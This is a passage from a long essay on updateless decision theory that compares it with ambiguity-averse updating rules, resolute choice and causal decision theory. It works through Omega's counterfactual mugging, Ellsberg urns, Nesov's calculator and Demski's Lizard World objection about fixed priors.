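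One way to keep both axioms is to give up ordering, the requirement that the agent can compare any two acts. The agent then prefers one act to another only when that act has higher expected utility under every prior in its set. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) describes a result by Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci that if such unanimous preferences satisfy dynamic consistency and consequentialism, the agent must update each prior by Bayes' rule. But in Ellsberg's urn, red is more likely than black under some priors and less likely under others, both before and after the announcement, so the agent can't use unanimity to decide how to bet.

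### Updating to fit the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism so that the agent sticks to its plan. Under their rules, the agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its priors, chosen so that what it planned to do is still its best option after the observation. The choice of priors depends on the plan and on what else the agent could have done.

In game B, the agent planned to bet on black. Suppose it could also choose between red and black by tossing a fair coin, which would give it an even chance of winning and so be worth 5. So that black remains its best option, the agent keeps only the priors with at least 30 black balls. The worst case for black is then 5 and the worst case for red is 3.33. In game A, it keeps only the priors with at most 30 black balls, so the worst case for red is 5 and the worst case for black is 0. The agent therefore forms different beliefs about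 the same urn in the two games, even though it hears the same announcement.

The agent can't avoid this by keeping only the prior with exactly 30 black balls, because Hanany and Klibanoff add a hedge, an option that pays 19/36 of the prize, or about 5.28, on red and on black alike. The hedge isn't good enough to change either plan. But under that prior, red and black are worth only 5 each in both games, so the agent will take the hedge instead. To stick to red in game A, it has to discard every prior with more than 26 black balls, and to stick to black in game B, every prior with fewer than 34, so it can't keep any prior in both games.

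A second paper by Hanany and Klibanoff, *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (2008), extends the approach to agents that consider more than the worst case. In one of its examples, the agent thinks an urn is equally likely to contain 20 or 40 black balls, and dislikes bets whose expected payoff differs much between the two cases. The urn has more yellow balls if it has 20 black ones, so when the agent learns that the ball drawn isn't yellow, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of 20 black balls from 0.5 to about 0.417. The paper's rule lowers it to 0.459 if the agent had planned to bet on red and to 0.376 if it had planned to bet on black.

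Hanany and Klibanoff defend such rules on the grounds that no other way of updating does better by the agent's original preferences, so the agent would want to adopt them in advance. The same argument supports UDT. The difference is that Hanany and Klibanoff adjust the agent's new beliefs until the planned act is best according to those beliefs, while an updateless agent looks up what its policy prescribes.

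### The sunk-cost objection

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008) that this kind of consistency leads to a familiar mistake. In their example, the agent can pay a fee before the draw to raise the payment for a yellow ball from 0 to 10. If it doesn't pay, it plays game A, which is worth 3.33. If it does, it plays game B, which is worth 6.67 minus the fee. With a fee of 3, game B is worth 3.67, so the agent pays and plans to bet on black.

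Suppose it then hears that the ball isn't yellow. The fee can't be recovered and the higher payment for yellow is no longer available, so the agent has the same information and the same two bets as if it had never paid. Yet it bets on black if it paid and on red if it didn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to letting a sunk cost influence a decision, which economics students learn not to do. They call a choice rational if the agent would not regret it after someone explained the analysis, and think an agent should find this one very embarrassing. They also object that Hanany and Klibanoff's agent uses the best act to work out its updated beliefs, which reverses the usual order of updating beliefs first and then choosing an act.

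Siniscalchi replies that the fee is a distraction because it affects which game the agent decides to play but has no direct effect on the bet. The same pattern would appear if the fee were zero and we looked at the two games separately. He adds that Hanany and Klibanoff specifically set out to allow preferences that depend on context. Objecting that the agent takes account of a payment it can no longer receive restates consequentialism, so the objection needn't trouble someone who has thought it over and rejects consequentialism.

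But Siniscalchi has his own doubts about their approach. In one of his examples, the agent also knows that there are at most 30 black balls. If yellow pays nothing, the agent keeps all its priors after hearing that the ball isn't yellow, so it is unsure of the odds. If yellow pays as much as a winning bet, betting on black is one of two equally good plans, and to stick to it the agent must discard every prior except the one with exactly 30 black balls. The same announcement therefore leaves the agent with ambiguity in one game and precise odds in the other. Siniscalchi finds this hard to accept, because we usually think of ambiguity as a lack of information. He also notes that the problem arises only under ambiguity. When an agent's judgements of likelihood fit a single probability function, it can violate consequentialism without changing its view of the relative likelihood of events.

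An updateless agent, as usually defined, has a single prior and so avoids most of this. If its prior makes black more probable than red, it bets on black in both games, and otherwise it can bet on red in both. Whether it has paid the fee makes no difference, and it doesn't need to distort its beliefs. If we instead gave it a set of priors and had it choose the policy with the best worst case, it would bet on black after paying the fee and on red otherwise, so the sunk-cost objection would apply in full.

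Paying Omega is also different from honouring a sunk cost. A sunk cost is the same whatever the agent does next, but the $10,000 on heads depends on whether the agent would pay on tails. If Omega were going to hand over $10,000 on heads no matter what it predicted, an updateless agent would keep its $100 on tails, because the payment would add the same amount to the expected value of both policies. The agent considers an unrealized branch only when its policy affects what happens there.

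Al-Najjar and Weinstein's more basic complaint does carry over. They imagine asking the agent why a colour it has ruled out should still affect its bet, and we could ask an updateless agent the same question about heads. The agent can answer that its policy affects what happens if the coin lands heads, but that matters only if heads still has some weight, and the updateful agent gives it none. Siniscalchi's reply also works here, since the complaint assumes consequentialism, the axiom in dispute. But that reply doesn't give anyone who accepts consequentialism a reason to drop it.

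Al-Najjar and Weinstein resolve Ellsberg's case in a way that isn't available in Omega's. They think the fault lies in the preferences about ambiguity, which they explain as a habit suited to dealing with opponents who can rig the odds. If the agent adopts a single prior, its plan and later choice agree again, and it can keep both axioms. In Omega's case, the agent already has a single prior, and changing it rarely helps, because paying is the best policy under any prior that gives heads a probability above 1 in 101.

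### The price of keeping consequentialism

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also describe problems for an agent that obeys consequentialism but doesn't stick to its plans. Suppose it can either take the bet on red or yellow now, or pay a tiny fee to play game B. If it doesn't foresee its change of mind, it pays the fee, intending to bet on black, and then bets on red when it hears that the ball isn't yellow. It ends up with the bet on red or yellow minus the fee, which is worse in every possible world than taking that bet at the start.

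A more sophisticated agent foresees this and tries to bet before the announcement. In game B, its bet is worth 6.67 if it can commit to black without hearing whether the ball is yellow, but if it has to listen first, it will switch to red and get a bet worth 3.33. It would therefore pay up to 3.33 not to hear the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a statistician who avoided data in this way should be embarrassed. Siniscalchi objects to calling this an aversion to information, because the agent has to choose between learning something and being able to commit, and in this game commitment is worth more. If it could commit to a complete plan either way, information would never hurt it.

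An updateful agent that expects to meet Omega is in the same position. If it can bind itself before Omega makes its prediction, it would give up to $4,950 before the toss to commit itself to paying Omega on tails, which an updateless agent would do without being bound.

Whether this counts against the updateful agent depends on why an agent should want its earlier and later preferences to agree. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni doubts that rationality requires them to agree, and doubts UDT for the same reason. He appeals to *time-slice rationality*, a view from the philosopher Brian Hedden, on which a person at different times is not one unified decision-maker. If that's right, an agent that refuses to pay after seeing tails has failed to do what its earlier self wanted, but that alone doesn't make it irrational, any more than failing to do what someone else wanted would. Someone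 who holds this view can accept the calculation in favour of paying and still ask why the agent should follow the preferences it had before the toss.

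## Changing one's beliefs and changing the standpoint of evaluation

An agent that pays Omega on tails acts on the preferences it had before the toss, but it need not keep the beliefs it had then. The word "updating" covers two steps, revising one's estimate of which world is actual and evaluating one's options by the revised estimate. A Bayesian takes both steps together, but an agent can take the first without the second.

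The probabilities by which an agent scores its options are its *standpoint of evaluation*. They may or may not match its current beliefs, so there are four combinations:

| Beliefs after the observation | Standpoint of evaluation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | Posterior | An updateful agent, which knows the coin landed tails and refuses to pay |
| Posterior | Prior | An updateless agent that knows the coin landed tails and pays |
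| Prior | Prior | An algorithm that looks up its policy and pays, without ever computing a posterior |
| Prior | Posterior | A clerk who quotes prices from her firm's revised risk table, though the new data haven't changed her own opinion |

McAllister's algorithm belongs in the third row. An updateless agent that keeps a running posterior to summarize what it has seen belongs in the second row, and it makes the same choices as the algorithm in every problem.

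### Nearly certain of tails

Suppose a display reports how Omega's fair coin landed and is right 999 times in 1,000. Whenever the display shows tails, Omega asks for $100. If the coin actually landed heads, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that it predicts would pay on seeing tails. The probability that the coin lands heads and the display shows heads is 0.4995, and the same is true for tails. Each kind of mistake has probability 0.0005.

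The display shows tails. Before the agent answers Omega, someone asks it how probable heads is, and will penalize its answer by the squared error. If its policy is to answer *x*, the worlds in which the display shows tails add this to its expected penalty:

0.4995 × *x*² + 0.0005 × (1 − *x*)²

The sum is smallest when *x* is 0.0005/0.5, or 0.001. So under the best policy by the prior, the agent says that heads has one chance in a thousand. Someone else offers it a ticket for 95 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. The agent buys the ticket because doing so adds 0.4995 × $1 − 0.5 × $0.95, or about 2.5 cents, to its prior expected utility. If a friend is about to look at the coin, the agent will predict that the friend sees tails.

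The updateless agent then pays Omega. Its policy of paying costs $100 when the display shows tails and brings $10,000 when the coin landed heads. Each event has a prior probability of one half, so the policy is worth $4,950. An updateful agent states the same credence and buys the same ticket, but it values paying Omega at 0.001 × $10,000 − $100 = −$90, even if it assumes that paying would bring the prize if the display is wrong.

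The updateless agent used the same prior for all three decisions. The first two are separable, so the prior leads to the same choices as the posterior. The third, paying Omega, also affects what happens when the display shows heads, and in that decision the agent gives heads its full prior weight. The agent can assign heads a probability of 0.001 and still weigh its policies by even odds, because its belief about which world it is in is separate from how much each world counts in its choice.

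### Does an updateless agent avoid information?

In 2024, Martín Soto posted an essay on LessWrong about whether updatelessness solves coordination problems between agents. He twice described the updateless agent as scared of learning more. Yudkowsky replied that he did not recognize the idea in this description. A rational agent should never need to stay ignorant, he wrote, unless another agent perversely punishes it for learning something and is itself worse off for doing so. On his account, learning means reacting to news as one's past self would want one to react in that branch, so learning cannot put the agent in conflict with its past self or disrupt its coordination with the selves it would have been in other branches.

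The examples so far support Yudkowsky. The agent in Ellsberg's game would pay up to 3.33 not to hear an announcement because it chose by its updated beliefs and foresaw that hearing the announcement would lead it to abandon its plan. An updateless agent can hear the announcement and carry on with the plan.

Soto agreed and said he had caricatured the updateless agent for lay readers. In his restatement, the agent has to decide whether and how a future act should depend on future information. Letting the act depend on the information helps the agent respond well to what it learns, but can also let others exploit the agent.

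The game of chicken, which one of Soto's readers brought up, shows how. Two drivers head for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose one driver is the agent, and the other can lock her steering wheel in full view before the agent decides. If she locks it, the agent gets 1 for swerving and 0 for crashing. If she doesn't, she will swerve, and the agent can go straight and get 4. Some drivers are stubborn and always lock the wheel, while the rest can predict the agent and lock it only if they expect the agent to swerve. An agent that swerves when it sees a locked wheel will always see one, so it gets 1. An agent that goes straight whatever it sees gets 4 from the drivers who can predict it and 0 from the stubborn ones. If fewer than three quarters of drivers are stubborn, going straight is the better policy.

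Both agents learn from seeing the wheel. When the second agent sees that the wheel is locked, it knows that it has met a stubborn driver and correctly predicts a crash. It goes straight anyway because, under its policy, its steering does not depend on this information.

Soto still worries that no rule can tell every agent, whatever its beliefs, when to allow such dependence. For example, two updateless drivers may each assume that the other will give way, and crash. He also argues that the trade-off returns when an agent decides which information to use in settling it. He accepts Yudkowsky's account of what an updateless agent does, but doubts that updateless agents will do well with one another.

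### Resolute and sophisticated choice

Philosophers who study sequences of decisions distinguish *sophisticated* from *resolute* choosers. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will prefer at each later point, then picks the best plan it can expect to follow. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if it later prefers to do something else. If both learned of Omega's game before the toss, the sophisticated chooser would buy a contract that forced it to pay on tails, while the resolute chooser would pay without one.

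One reader objected to Soto's claim that the standard decision theories are unstable in this game, pointing out that a sophisticated chooser never adopts a plan that it would later abandon. Dai suggested testing instead whether an agent that could rewrite itself to use any decision theory would keep its current one. A sophisticated agent that hears of Omega's game before the toss would turn itself into an agent that pays.

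The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains resoluteness with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you $1 million, payable tomorrow morning, if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day. By the afternoon you either have the money or you don't, so drinking it will gain you nothing. But if you know you won't drink it, you can hardly intend to.

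David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that a rational agent deliberates in whatever way best serves its concerns. An agent that always picks the act that is best at the time of acting doesn't get the million, so that way of deliberating can't be the best one. They conclude that someone who did well to plan to drink the toxin should drink it. Other philosophers find this conclusion so implausible that they count it against the theory.

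Michael Bratman also defends sticking to plans, but he asks the agent to consider how it will see things when the plan is finished, and to avoid changes it will regret. It's hard to see how this would support paying Omega, since an agent that pays on tails ends up $100 poorer and gets nothing in return.

Resolute choice keeps dynamic consistency but gives up consequentialism. The value of a strategy then depends on events that did not occur, as Wakker explains in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* Game theorists take this dependence for granted, but it is controversial in decisions made by a single agent. Robert Strotz suggested in 1956 that nobody could choose this way without a device to bind them, while Mark Machina and McClennen have argued that an agent can do so without one.

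According to *Updateless decision theory and logical decision theory*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, resolute choice seems to have anticipated the key idea of UDT. Under both theories, the agent carries out the plan that was best beforehand, but the theories define "beforehand" differently. A resolute agent sticks to a plan it adopted at a particular moment, based on its beliefs at that moment. If it learns on Monday that Omega's coin landed tails and first considers Omega's offer on Tuesday, it will refuse, because refusing is the best plan given its Tuesday beliefs. An updateless agent will pay, because it uses its prior whichever day it does the calculation.

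In Nesov's original story, the agent hears of the deal only after the toss, so a resolute agent has no plan to honour. We could extend resolute choice by having the agent ask what it would have resolved to do had it considered the deal earlier, an idea that comes up in discussions of McClennen. But we would have to specify how much earlier, and the agent's standpoint becomes the updateless one only if that time is before it had observed anything. Even then, resolute choice has no equivalent of M, the part of UDT that covers how predictors and copies respond to the agent's policy.

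### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

What an agent can rationally plan to do may differ from what it can rationally do when the time comes, even if it learns nothing about the world in between. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls a plan *choosable* if it would be rational to select it in a hypothetical problem where the options are whole plans. A plan is *implementable* if, at each point, the agent could rationally do what the plan prescribes.

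Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, adapts a two-stage example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. First the agent takes either an opaque box alone or that box together with an empty one. The opaque box contains $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone. The agent can also let a coin toss decide, and the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land. In the second stage, the agent has to bet on whether the prediction was accurate. Betting that it was wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it wasn't wins $75 or loses $25. These are the average payoffs in dollars:

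| Plan | If the prediction was one box | If the prediction was two boxes | If the predictor foresaw the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on accurate | 125 | −75 | 125 |
| One box, bet on inaccurate | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Two boxes, bet on accurate | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Two boxes, bet on inaccurate | 175 | −25 | −25 |
| Toss a coin, bet on accurate | 75 | −25 | 25 |
| Toss a coin, bet on inaccurate | 125 | 25 | 75 |

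Schwarz uses causal decision theory, which takes the contents of the box as given. An agent choosing a whole plan could not settle on taking one box and betting on an accurate prediction. Once it was sure it would take one box, it would be sure that the box held $100, and then taking two boxes and betting on an inaccurate prediction would pay $175. The only plan it could settle on is to toss the coin and bet on an inaccurate prediction, which is worth $75.

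If the agent makes its choices one at a time, it can take one box and then bet on an accurate prediction, for $125. On the version of causal decision theory that Schwarz favours, it should do this. To get the $175, it would have to change both choices, but it controls only one at each stage. It would do worse if it could bind its future choices and did so.

Schwarz concludes that an agent should treat its future acts like someone else's. Asking which plan is best gives a distorted picture, because it assumes that the agent controls acts it doesn't yet control. This doesn't seem to count against UDT, even though UDT always asks which policy is best, because an updateless agent treats the prediction as something its policy affects. It therefore scores plans by the last column, where taking one box and betting on an accurate prediction comes first, and it has no reason to depart from that plan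 at either stage.

In Omega's game, the plan contains only one act, paying on tails, so a lack of control over later choices is no reason to refuse. A causal decision theorist can still object that the agent doesn't control Omega's prediction.

### What makes a credence a belief

We usually think of people's beliefs as what guides their actions, given what they want. If an agent is 99.9 percent sure that a coin landed tails but weighs heads and tails equally when it chooses, we might doubt that it really believes the coin landed tails.

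One answer is that the agent's credences do guide its choices in separable problems. Its credence about the coin explains why it buys the ticket and what it expects its friend to see. We could measure that credence by the highest price the agent would pay for such a ticket, provided that buying one has no effect in other branches. If a predictor rewards the answer "red" in another branch, an agent may claim to be certain that a ball is red. But the price it would pay for a side bet that the predictor ignores would show that it is only 75 percent confident.

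On this account, McAllister's algorithm has the same beliefs as a Bayesian, because it would buy the same tickets. An agent whose every choice had effects in other branches would be harder to interpret. It might still keep a posterior as a record of what it had seen, but we couldn't reliably infer that posterior from its choices.

Dai has remarked that a UDT agent need not have separate beliefs and values. He imagined three boxes. One holds an apple and another an orange, and both are free. The third is opaque, costs a penny and holds one fruit or the other, depending on a coin toss. An expected utility maximizer that cares only about the fruit and the money has no reason to choose the third box, since the average value of the two fruits can't exceed the value of the better one. But a UDT agent can treat the two ways the coin might land as two programs, and prefer getting an apple in one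 and an orange in the other to getting the same fruit in both. It then pays the penny because it values the combination of outcomes. Dai says it has no belief about which program is the real world.

Some readers replied that a utility function can include anything, even a liking for opaque boxes. Others said the agent could save the penny by tossing it to choose between the free boxes. But an agent that tossed the penny for variety across the two programs would have the preference Dai described. And if the value of an apple in one program depends on what happens in the other, we can no longer use the agent's choices to separate how probable it thinks each program is from how much it cares about the outcome there. The distinction between belief and standpoint therefore applies only to agents whose preferences can be divided into a prior and a utility for each world, such as the agent facing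 Omega.

### Nesov's calculator

Nesov tests the distinction in *Counterfactual Calculation and Observational Knowledge*. You are taking a test that asks whether Q, a formula too complicated to work out by hand, is even. You start with no reason to favour either answer. Your calculator is right 99 percent of the time and its errors are random. It shows "even", so you write "even". Omega then asks you to consider the worlds in which the same calculator, given the same formula, showed "odd". You choose an answer, and Omega will write it on the test sheet in those worlds, regardless of what your counterpart there does.

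The case for "even" is that Q is the same number in every world, so if you are 99 percent sure that Q is even, you should be equally sure that a calculator showing "odd" has made a mistake. One reader found this easy and asked what he was missing.

The updateless calculation favours "odd". Before the calculator shows anything, the probability that Q is odd and the display shows "odd" is 0.495, while the probability that Q is even and the display shows "odd" is only 0.005. Writing "even" on your own sheet and "odd" on the other gives a right answer with probability 0.99. Writing "even" on both gives a right answer only if Q is even, which has a prior probability of 0.5. Nesov accepted this result but thought it left the puzzle unexplained, because after looking at the display you do seem to *know* that Q is probably even.

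A third calculation starts from your 99 percent credence but also considers how many worlds your answer will affect. If Q is even, the display shows "odd" in 1 percent of worlds, and if Q is odd, it does so in 99 percent. The table compares the three ways to score your answer for the other sheet:

| Basis for the score | Score for "even" | Score for "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Your credence about Q | 0.99 | 0.01 |
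| Your credence times the share of worlds affected | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 |
| The prior times the share of worlds affected | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 |

The commenter who proposed the third calculation noticed that it ends in a tie, and chose "odd" because he was averse to risk. In a long argument with Nesov, he claimed that a tie is also the correct updateless result. Suppose Omega visits one world at random and offers to copy the answer shown there onto the sheets in all the worlds where the display differs. If you agree, there is a 99 percent chance that every sheet will be right and a 1 percent chance that every sheet will be wrong. Declining guarantees that 99 percent of the sheets will be right, so the expected share of correct sheets is the same either way.

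Nesov replied that in his story, Omega appears where the calculator shows "even", so the policy to evaluate is writing "even" on both sheets. The commenter thought that this built an observation into the problem without updating on it, which leads to errors. He gave the example of an urn that is equally likely to hold nine tenths red balls or nine tenths blue balls. You draw a red ball, put it back, and draw again, winning 1 if the second ball matches the first and losing 2 if it doesn't. If you take the red ball as given but still consider the two urns equally likely, the second draw seems to have an expected value of −0.5. Its actual expected value is 0.46, because the two balls match 82 percent of the time. Nesov answered that every thought experiment has to take something as given, and that this does no harm if the choice has no relevant effects outside the situation described.

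They were analysing different games. If Omega visits a world at random, the display it finds there is evidence about Q, and a policy of copying the display uses that evidence. If Omega always visits worlds that show "even", its visit is no evidence about Q, and you will give the same instruction to write "even" whether Q is even or odd. Other readers asked how Omega had selected the other worlds, and one thought the right answer depends on where those worlds diverge from yours. In that reader's view, you should say "even" if Omega merely changes the display, but "odd" if it corrects a fault inside the calculator.

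The case works equally well without mathematics. Another reader replaced Q with a coin in a sealed box and the calculator with an unreliable scanner, and Nesov agreed that nothing important had changed. In either version, you can be 99 percent sure of the answer and write it on your own sheet. To use your prior to choose an answer for the other sheet, you also need to know what Omega would have done if the device had shown you the opposite result.

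## The complaint that a fixed prior never drops worlds ruled out by evidence

An updateless agent can be certain that Omega's coin landed tails and still give heads half the weight when it decides whether to pay. Nothing it observes later will reduce that weight. This worries people who want a theory for agents that must learn what kind of world they live in, since learning normally means that some possibilities stop mattering.

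A separate complaint, easily confused with this one, is that the agent ignores evidence. One critic of functional decision theory imagined having a prior that favoured avocado sandwiches over hummus ones, then tasting both and preferring hummus. Choosing by the prior seems to mean eating the avocado sandwich. But "eat whichever tasted better" is also a policy, and it is the best one for the same reason that heeding the forecast was best for the walker.

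Meacham (2009) makes the same point in *Binding and Its Consequences* about committal decision theory, an academic theory similar to UDT that scores whole strategies using the agent's initial credences. The agent's evidence affects which act its strategy prescribes, but not how the strategies rank.

So the agent does not ignore evidence. But if the payoff in another branch depends on what the policy prescribes in this one, no amount of evidence against that branch reduces its weight. Demski (2024) argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that this can stop an updateless agent from learning in any useful sense.

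### The same coin every week

Demski begins with a repeated counterfactual mugging. Omega asks the agent for $100 after a coin lands tails, and the agent pays. A week later Omega makes the same request, based on the same toss, and explains that it will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated the agent's behaviour after tails and paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which the simulated agent gave up $100.

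Paying in the hundredth week adds $4,950 to the policy's prior expected utility, just as it did in the first week. By then the agent has lost $10,000 and knows it will never get anything back.

Compare an Omega that tosses a new coin each week:

| After a hundred weeks of paying | One toss for all the weeks | A new toss each week |
|---|---|---|
| Prior expected total | $495,000 | $495,000 |
| Possible results | +$1,000,000 or −$10,000 | Usually within about $100,000 of $495,000 |
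| Chance of an overall loss | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ |

If the coin is tossed anew each time, one heads covers the losses from 99 tails and leaves $100 over. An agent that follows this policy can defend it by pointing to its bank balance, but after a single toss that landed tails, it can defend the policy only with a calculation.

New tosses also let the agent find out whether the deal is genuine. Suppose its prior gives Omega a 10 percent chance of being honest, and that a dishonest Omega reports tails every week and never pays. An honest one reports every toss truthfully, even to an agent that would refuse. The best policy is to pay the first three times but refuse if the fourth report is also tails. After three tails, being willing to pay again changes the expected value by 0.1 × ⅛ × $4,950 − 0.9 × $100, or about −$28. If Omega ever reports heads, the agent knows it is honest and pays from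 then on. With a single toss, being willing to pay is worth 0.1 × $4,950 − 0.9 × $100 = $405 every week, so the agent pays forever. Once it has heard tails, it can't tell an honest Omega from a dishonest one, because both will keep asking for money and giving nothing.

Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth payment. For those who don't, he replaces the coin with a binary digit of π, which could not have been different. In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one reader would keep paying in the coin case but leaned towards never paying in the digit case, because a world with a different digit would be inconsistent. Another was happy to pay for the rest of his life, and his main reservation was about trusting someone who doesn't mention the later payments at the start. Over 50 years, $100 a week comes to $260,000, compared with $26 million if the coin had landed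 heads.

Other readers objected that the repetition adds nothing, since Omega might as well appear once and ask for a regular payment. Demski accepts the arithmetic. Repeating the mugging multiplies the cost on tails and the gain on heads by the same number, so the comparison stays the same. He assumes that the agent values later money less, which keeps the totals finite even though the payments never end, and reduces the cost and the gain by the same proportion. The agent also learns nothing more about the coin after the first week, when it was already certain of tails. Anyone who thinks it should pay at first and stop later needs to say what has changed. Running out of savings would be a reason to stop, but one unrelated to evidence.

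The case therefore makes the cost of paying Omega more vivid but gives no new argument against paying. Demski conceded in the comments that it persuades only people who already share his intuition, and he thought his second case worked better.

### Lizard World

This time the agent is on Earth, but its prior also gave some probability to being in Lizard World. The lizards admire updateful behaviour for its own sake. They reward anyone whose policy is to behave updatefully everywhere except in response to their own offer, which is itself a kind of counterfactual mugging. An updateful agent can ignore the lizards because it knows it is on Earth, but an updateless agent that is just as sure of this still takes them into account, because its behaviour on Earth is part of the policy they would have rewarded.

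Let *ε* be the prior probability of Lizard World and *R* the reward. The remaining probability, 1 − *ε*, goes to an Earth where Omega offers the usual deal once. A policy of paying is worth (1 − *ε*) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth *ε* × *R*. The agent refuses when

*R* > $4,950 × (1 − *ε*)/*ε*

| Prior probability of Lizard World | Reward above which the agent refuses Omega |
|---|---|
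| 1 in 2 | $4,950 |
| 1 in 100 | $490,050 |
| 1 in a million | About $4.95 billion |
| 1 in a billion | About $4.95 trillion |

No-mega, the character who rewards agents for refusing Omega, poses a similar problem, but the lizards judge the agent's conduct as a whole, so their reward has to outweigh everything the agent would otherwise gain from being updateless. If the agent expected a hundred muggings on new coins and the lizards demanded that it refuse them all, the lizards in a one-in-a-million Lizard World would have to offer about $495 billion.

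The lizards could just as well reward agents that would name urn A whatever balls they drew. Following the majority colour over 25 draws wins more than 99 percent of the time, while always naming A wins half the time. If the prior gives the lizards odds of one in a million, a reward worth 500,000 times the prize is enough to make the agent say A after 25 blue balls in a row. The agent is still almost certain that the urn is B, and would bet on B if the bet didn't affect the lizards' reward. Guessing the urn is no longer a separable problem once the prior includes lizards in another branch who reward a particular answer.

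When people say that UDT pays Omega, they usually assume a prior that contains only the two outcomes of a coin flip. Demski thinks a realistic agent would have to meet three conditions: it has been in the world for a while and learned a good deal about it, it has enough evidence to be confident that it faces Omega's offer, and nothing else in its prior bears on the choice. He finds the third condition hard to believe.

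An agent that has to learn about an unfamiliar world needs a broad prior. The standard example is the Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every world a computer program could generate, and more to worlds with shorter programs. Such a prior includes Lizard World and many other worlds with demands of their own. A narrower prior could leave them out, but it might also leave out the world the agent actually lives in, and no observation can raise a probability from zero.

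One commenter asked whether this was a problem for UDT in particular. An ordinary Bayesian might have a prior that gives significant weight to a God who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples. That agent would never eat apples.

Demski agreed that updateful agents have this problem, but he thinks UDT has it significantly worse. An updateful agent can lower the probability of a strange hypothesis when the evidence goes against it. A prior that favours simple hypotheses will mostly give low weight to those that need elaborate exceptions to escape refutation. Anyone training the agent can also correct its estimates of how good outcomes would be. None of this helps an updateless agent with Lizard World, because that world's weight in the agent's calculation depends only on its prior probability. Both agents still give weight to the apple God, because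 no earthly evidence counts against him. So the updateless agent has every problem of this kind that the updateful agent has, plus those from worlds the updateful agent has ruled out.

A preference for simplicity might not keep Lizard World's prior probability low either, because if the lizards reward good behaviour in every world, a description of them needn't mention Earth. Limiting how good an outcome can be would help more. If no reward could be worth more than $1 billion, Lizard World would need a prior probability above roughly one in 200,000 to stop the agent from paying Omega. The lizards would also have to spread a limited reward over all the worlds they cared about, leaving little at stake in any one world. But, as Demski notes, they could avoid this by rewarding only agents who comply in every world.

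### Whether the strange worlds cancel out

Another commenter pointed out that for every Lizard World that rewards some act, there might be an anti-Lizard World that penalizes it. The agent's behavior would change only if one kind outweighed the other. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case when he suggested that an agent with a broad prior would probably fail to learn. He still doubted that everything would cancel out, and expected many situations in which other possibilities influenced the agent more than what it knew about its own branch.

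He seems right to doubt it. Suppose Lizard World has a probability of one in a million and anti-Lizard World nine in ten million, and each offers $100 billion. They nearly balance, but the difference still gives a policy of refusing Omega $10,000 in expectation, about twice what paying is worth. With large enough rewards, even a slight imbalance determines what the agent does, so the worlds would have to balance almost perfectly for every act it might consider. The commenter's point does count against the idea that such an agent would *systematically* behave updatefully, because we would have no reason to expect the leftover rewards to favour any particular kind of conduct.

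Another participant in the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argued that limits on computing power are a reason to ignore the lizards. An agent with limited resources should think about worlds that are more probable and easier to analyse. If Lizard World has similar limits, the lizards probably won't spend time on us. If they have vastly more computing power, we can't work out what they want, so they gain nothing by trying to influence us. On this view, only a small set of worlds should affect an agent's updateless decisions, such as the different ways a real dilemma with its neighbours might have turned out.

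This may well describe how a sensible agent would spend its time. But it only justifies not looking at worlds like Lizard World, and doesn't show that the agent would find nothing if it looked. Lizard World takes a few sentences to describe and one line of algebra to evaluate, and once an agent has done the algebra, limited computing power is no reason to discard the answer. The justification also weakens as an agent gains resources, and it would be strange if an agent were protected from Lizard World only by being unable to think about it.

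### Old mistakes

A prior can also be wrong in more ordinary ways. In the essay that led to his exchange with Yudkowsky, Martín Soto warned that updateless agents might act very foolishly because of mistaken beliefs they had when they fixed their priors. He doesn't think an agent ever knows enough to fix its prior safely, because there is always more to learn and it is hard to judge beforehand which information will matter. Someone who has thought about the game of chicken for three seconds may miss most of what is relevant and conclude that the best plan is never to swerve. People today know much more than that, but he thinks we too could be badly wrong about the conflicts that more capable agents will face.

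A reader was surprised that an agent could stay consistent over time and still do badly in predictable ways. Soto answered that only someone better informed than the agent could have predicted this, because the agent's policy looks as good as any when judged by its own prior.

Soto compared the updateless agent to a gambler who always maximizes expected wealth. Such a gambler tends to be ruined sooner than one who stakes a prudent fraction of his money on each bet. Updateful agents might likewise last longer because they don't stake everything on the prior. But Soto also acknowledged that they might lose most of what they have to opponents who exploit them, and he didn't claim to know which effect is larger.

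In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), Cole Wyeth gives a more general diagnosis, that consistency and learning can conflict at the extremes. The usual arguments for Bayesianism appeal to consistency but don't determine which prior to start from, and Wyeth regards a prior that captures nothing about reality as a set of mistaken beliefs. He usually finds this tolerable because he expects the posteriors from reasonable priors to agree in practice as evidence comes in. But an updateless agent chooses by its original prior, so this agreement doesn't help.

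Suppose two agents meet Omega, one with a prior probability of 1/2 for heads and the other with 1/200. Both see tails, and from then on they agree completely about how the coin landed. But paying is the best policy only if the prior probability of heads is above 1/101, so the first agent pays and the second refuses, even if Omega comes back every week to ask about the same toss.

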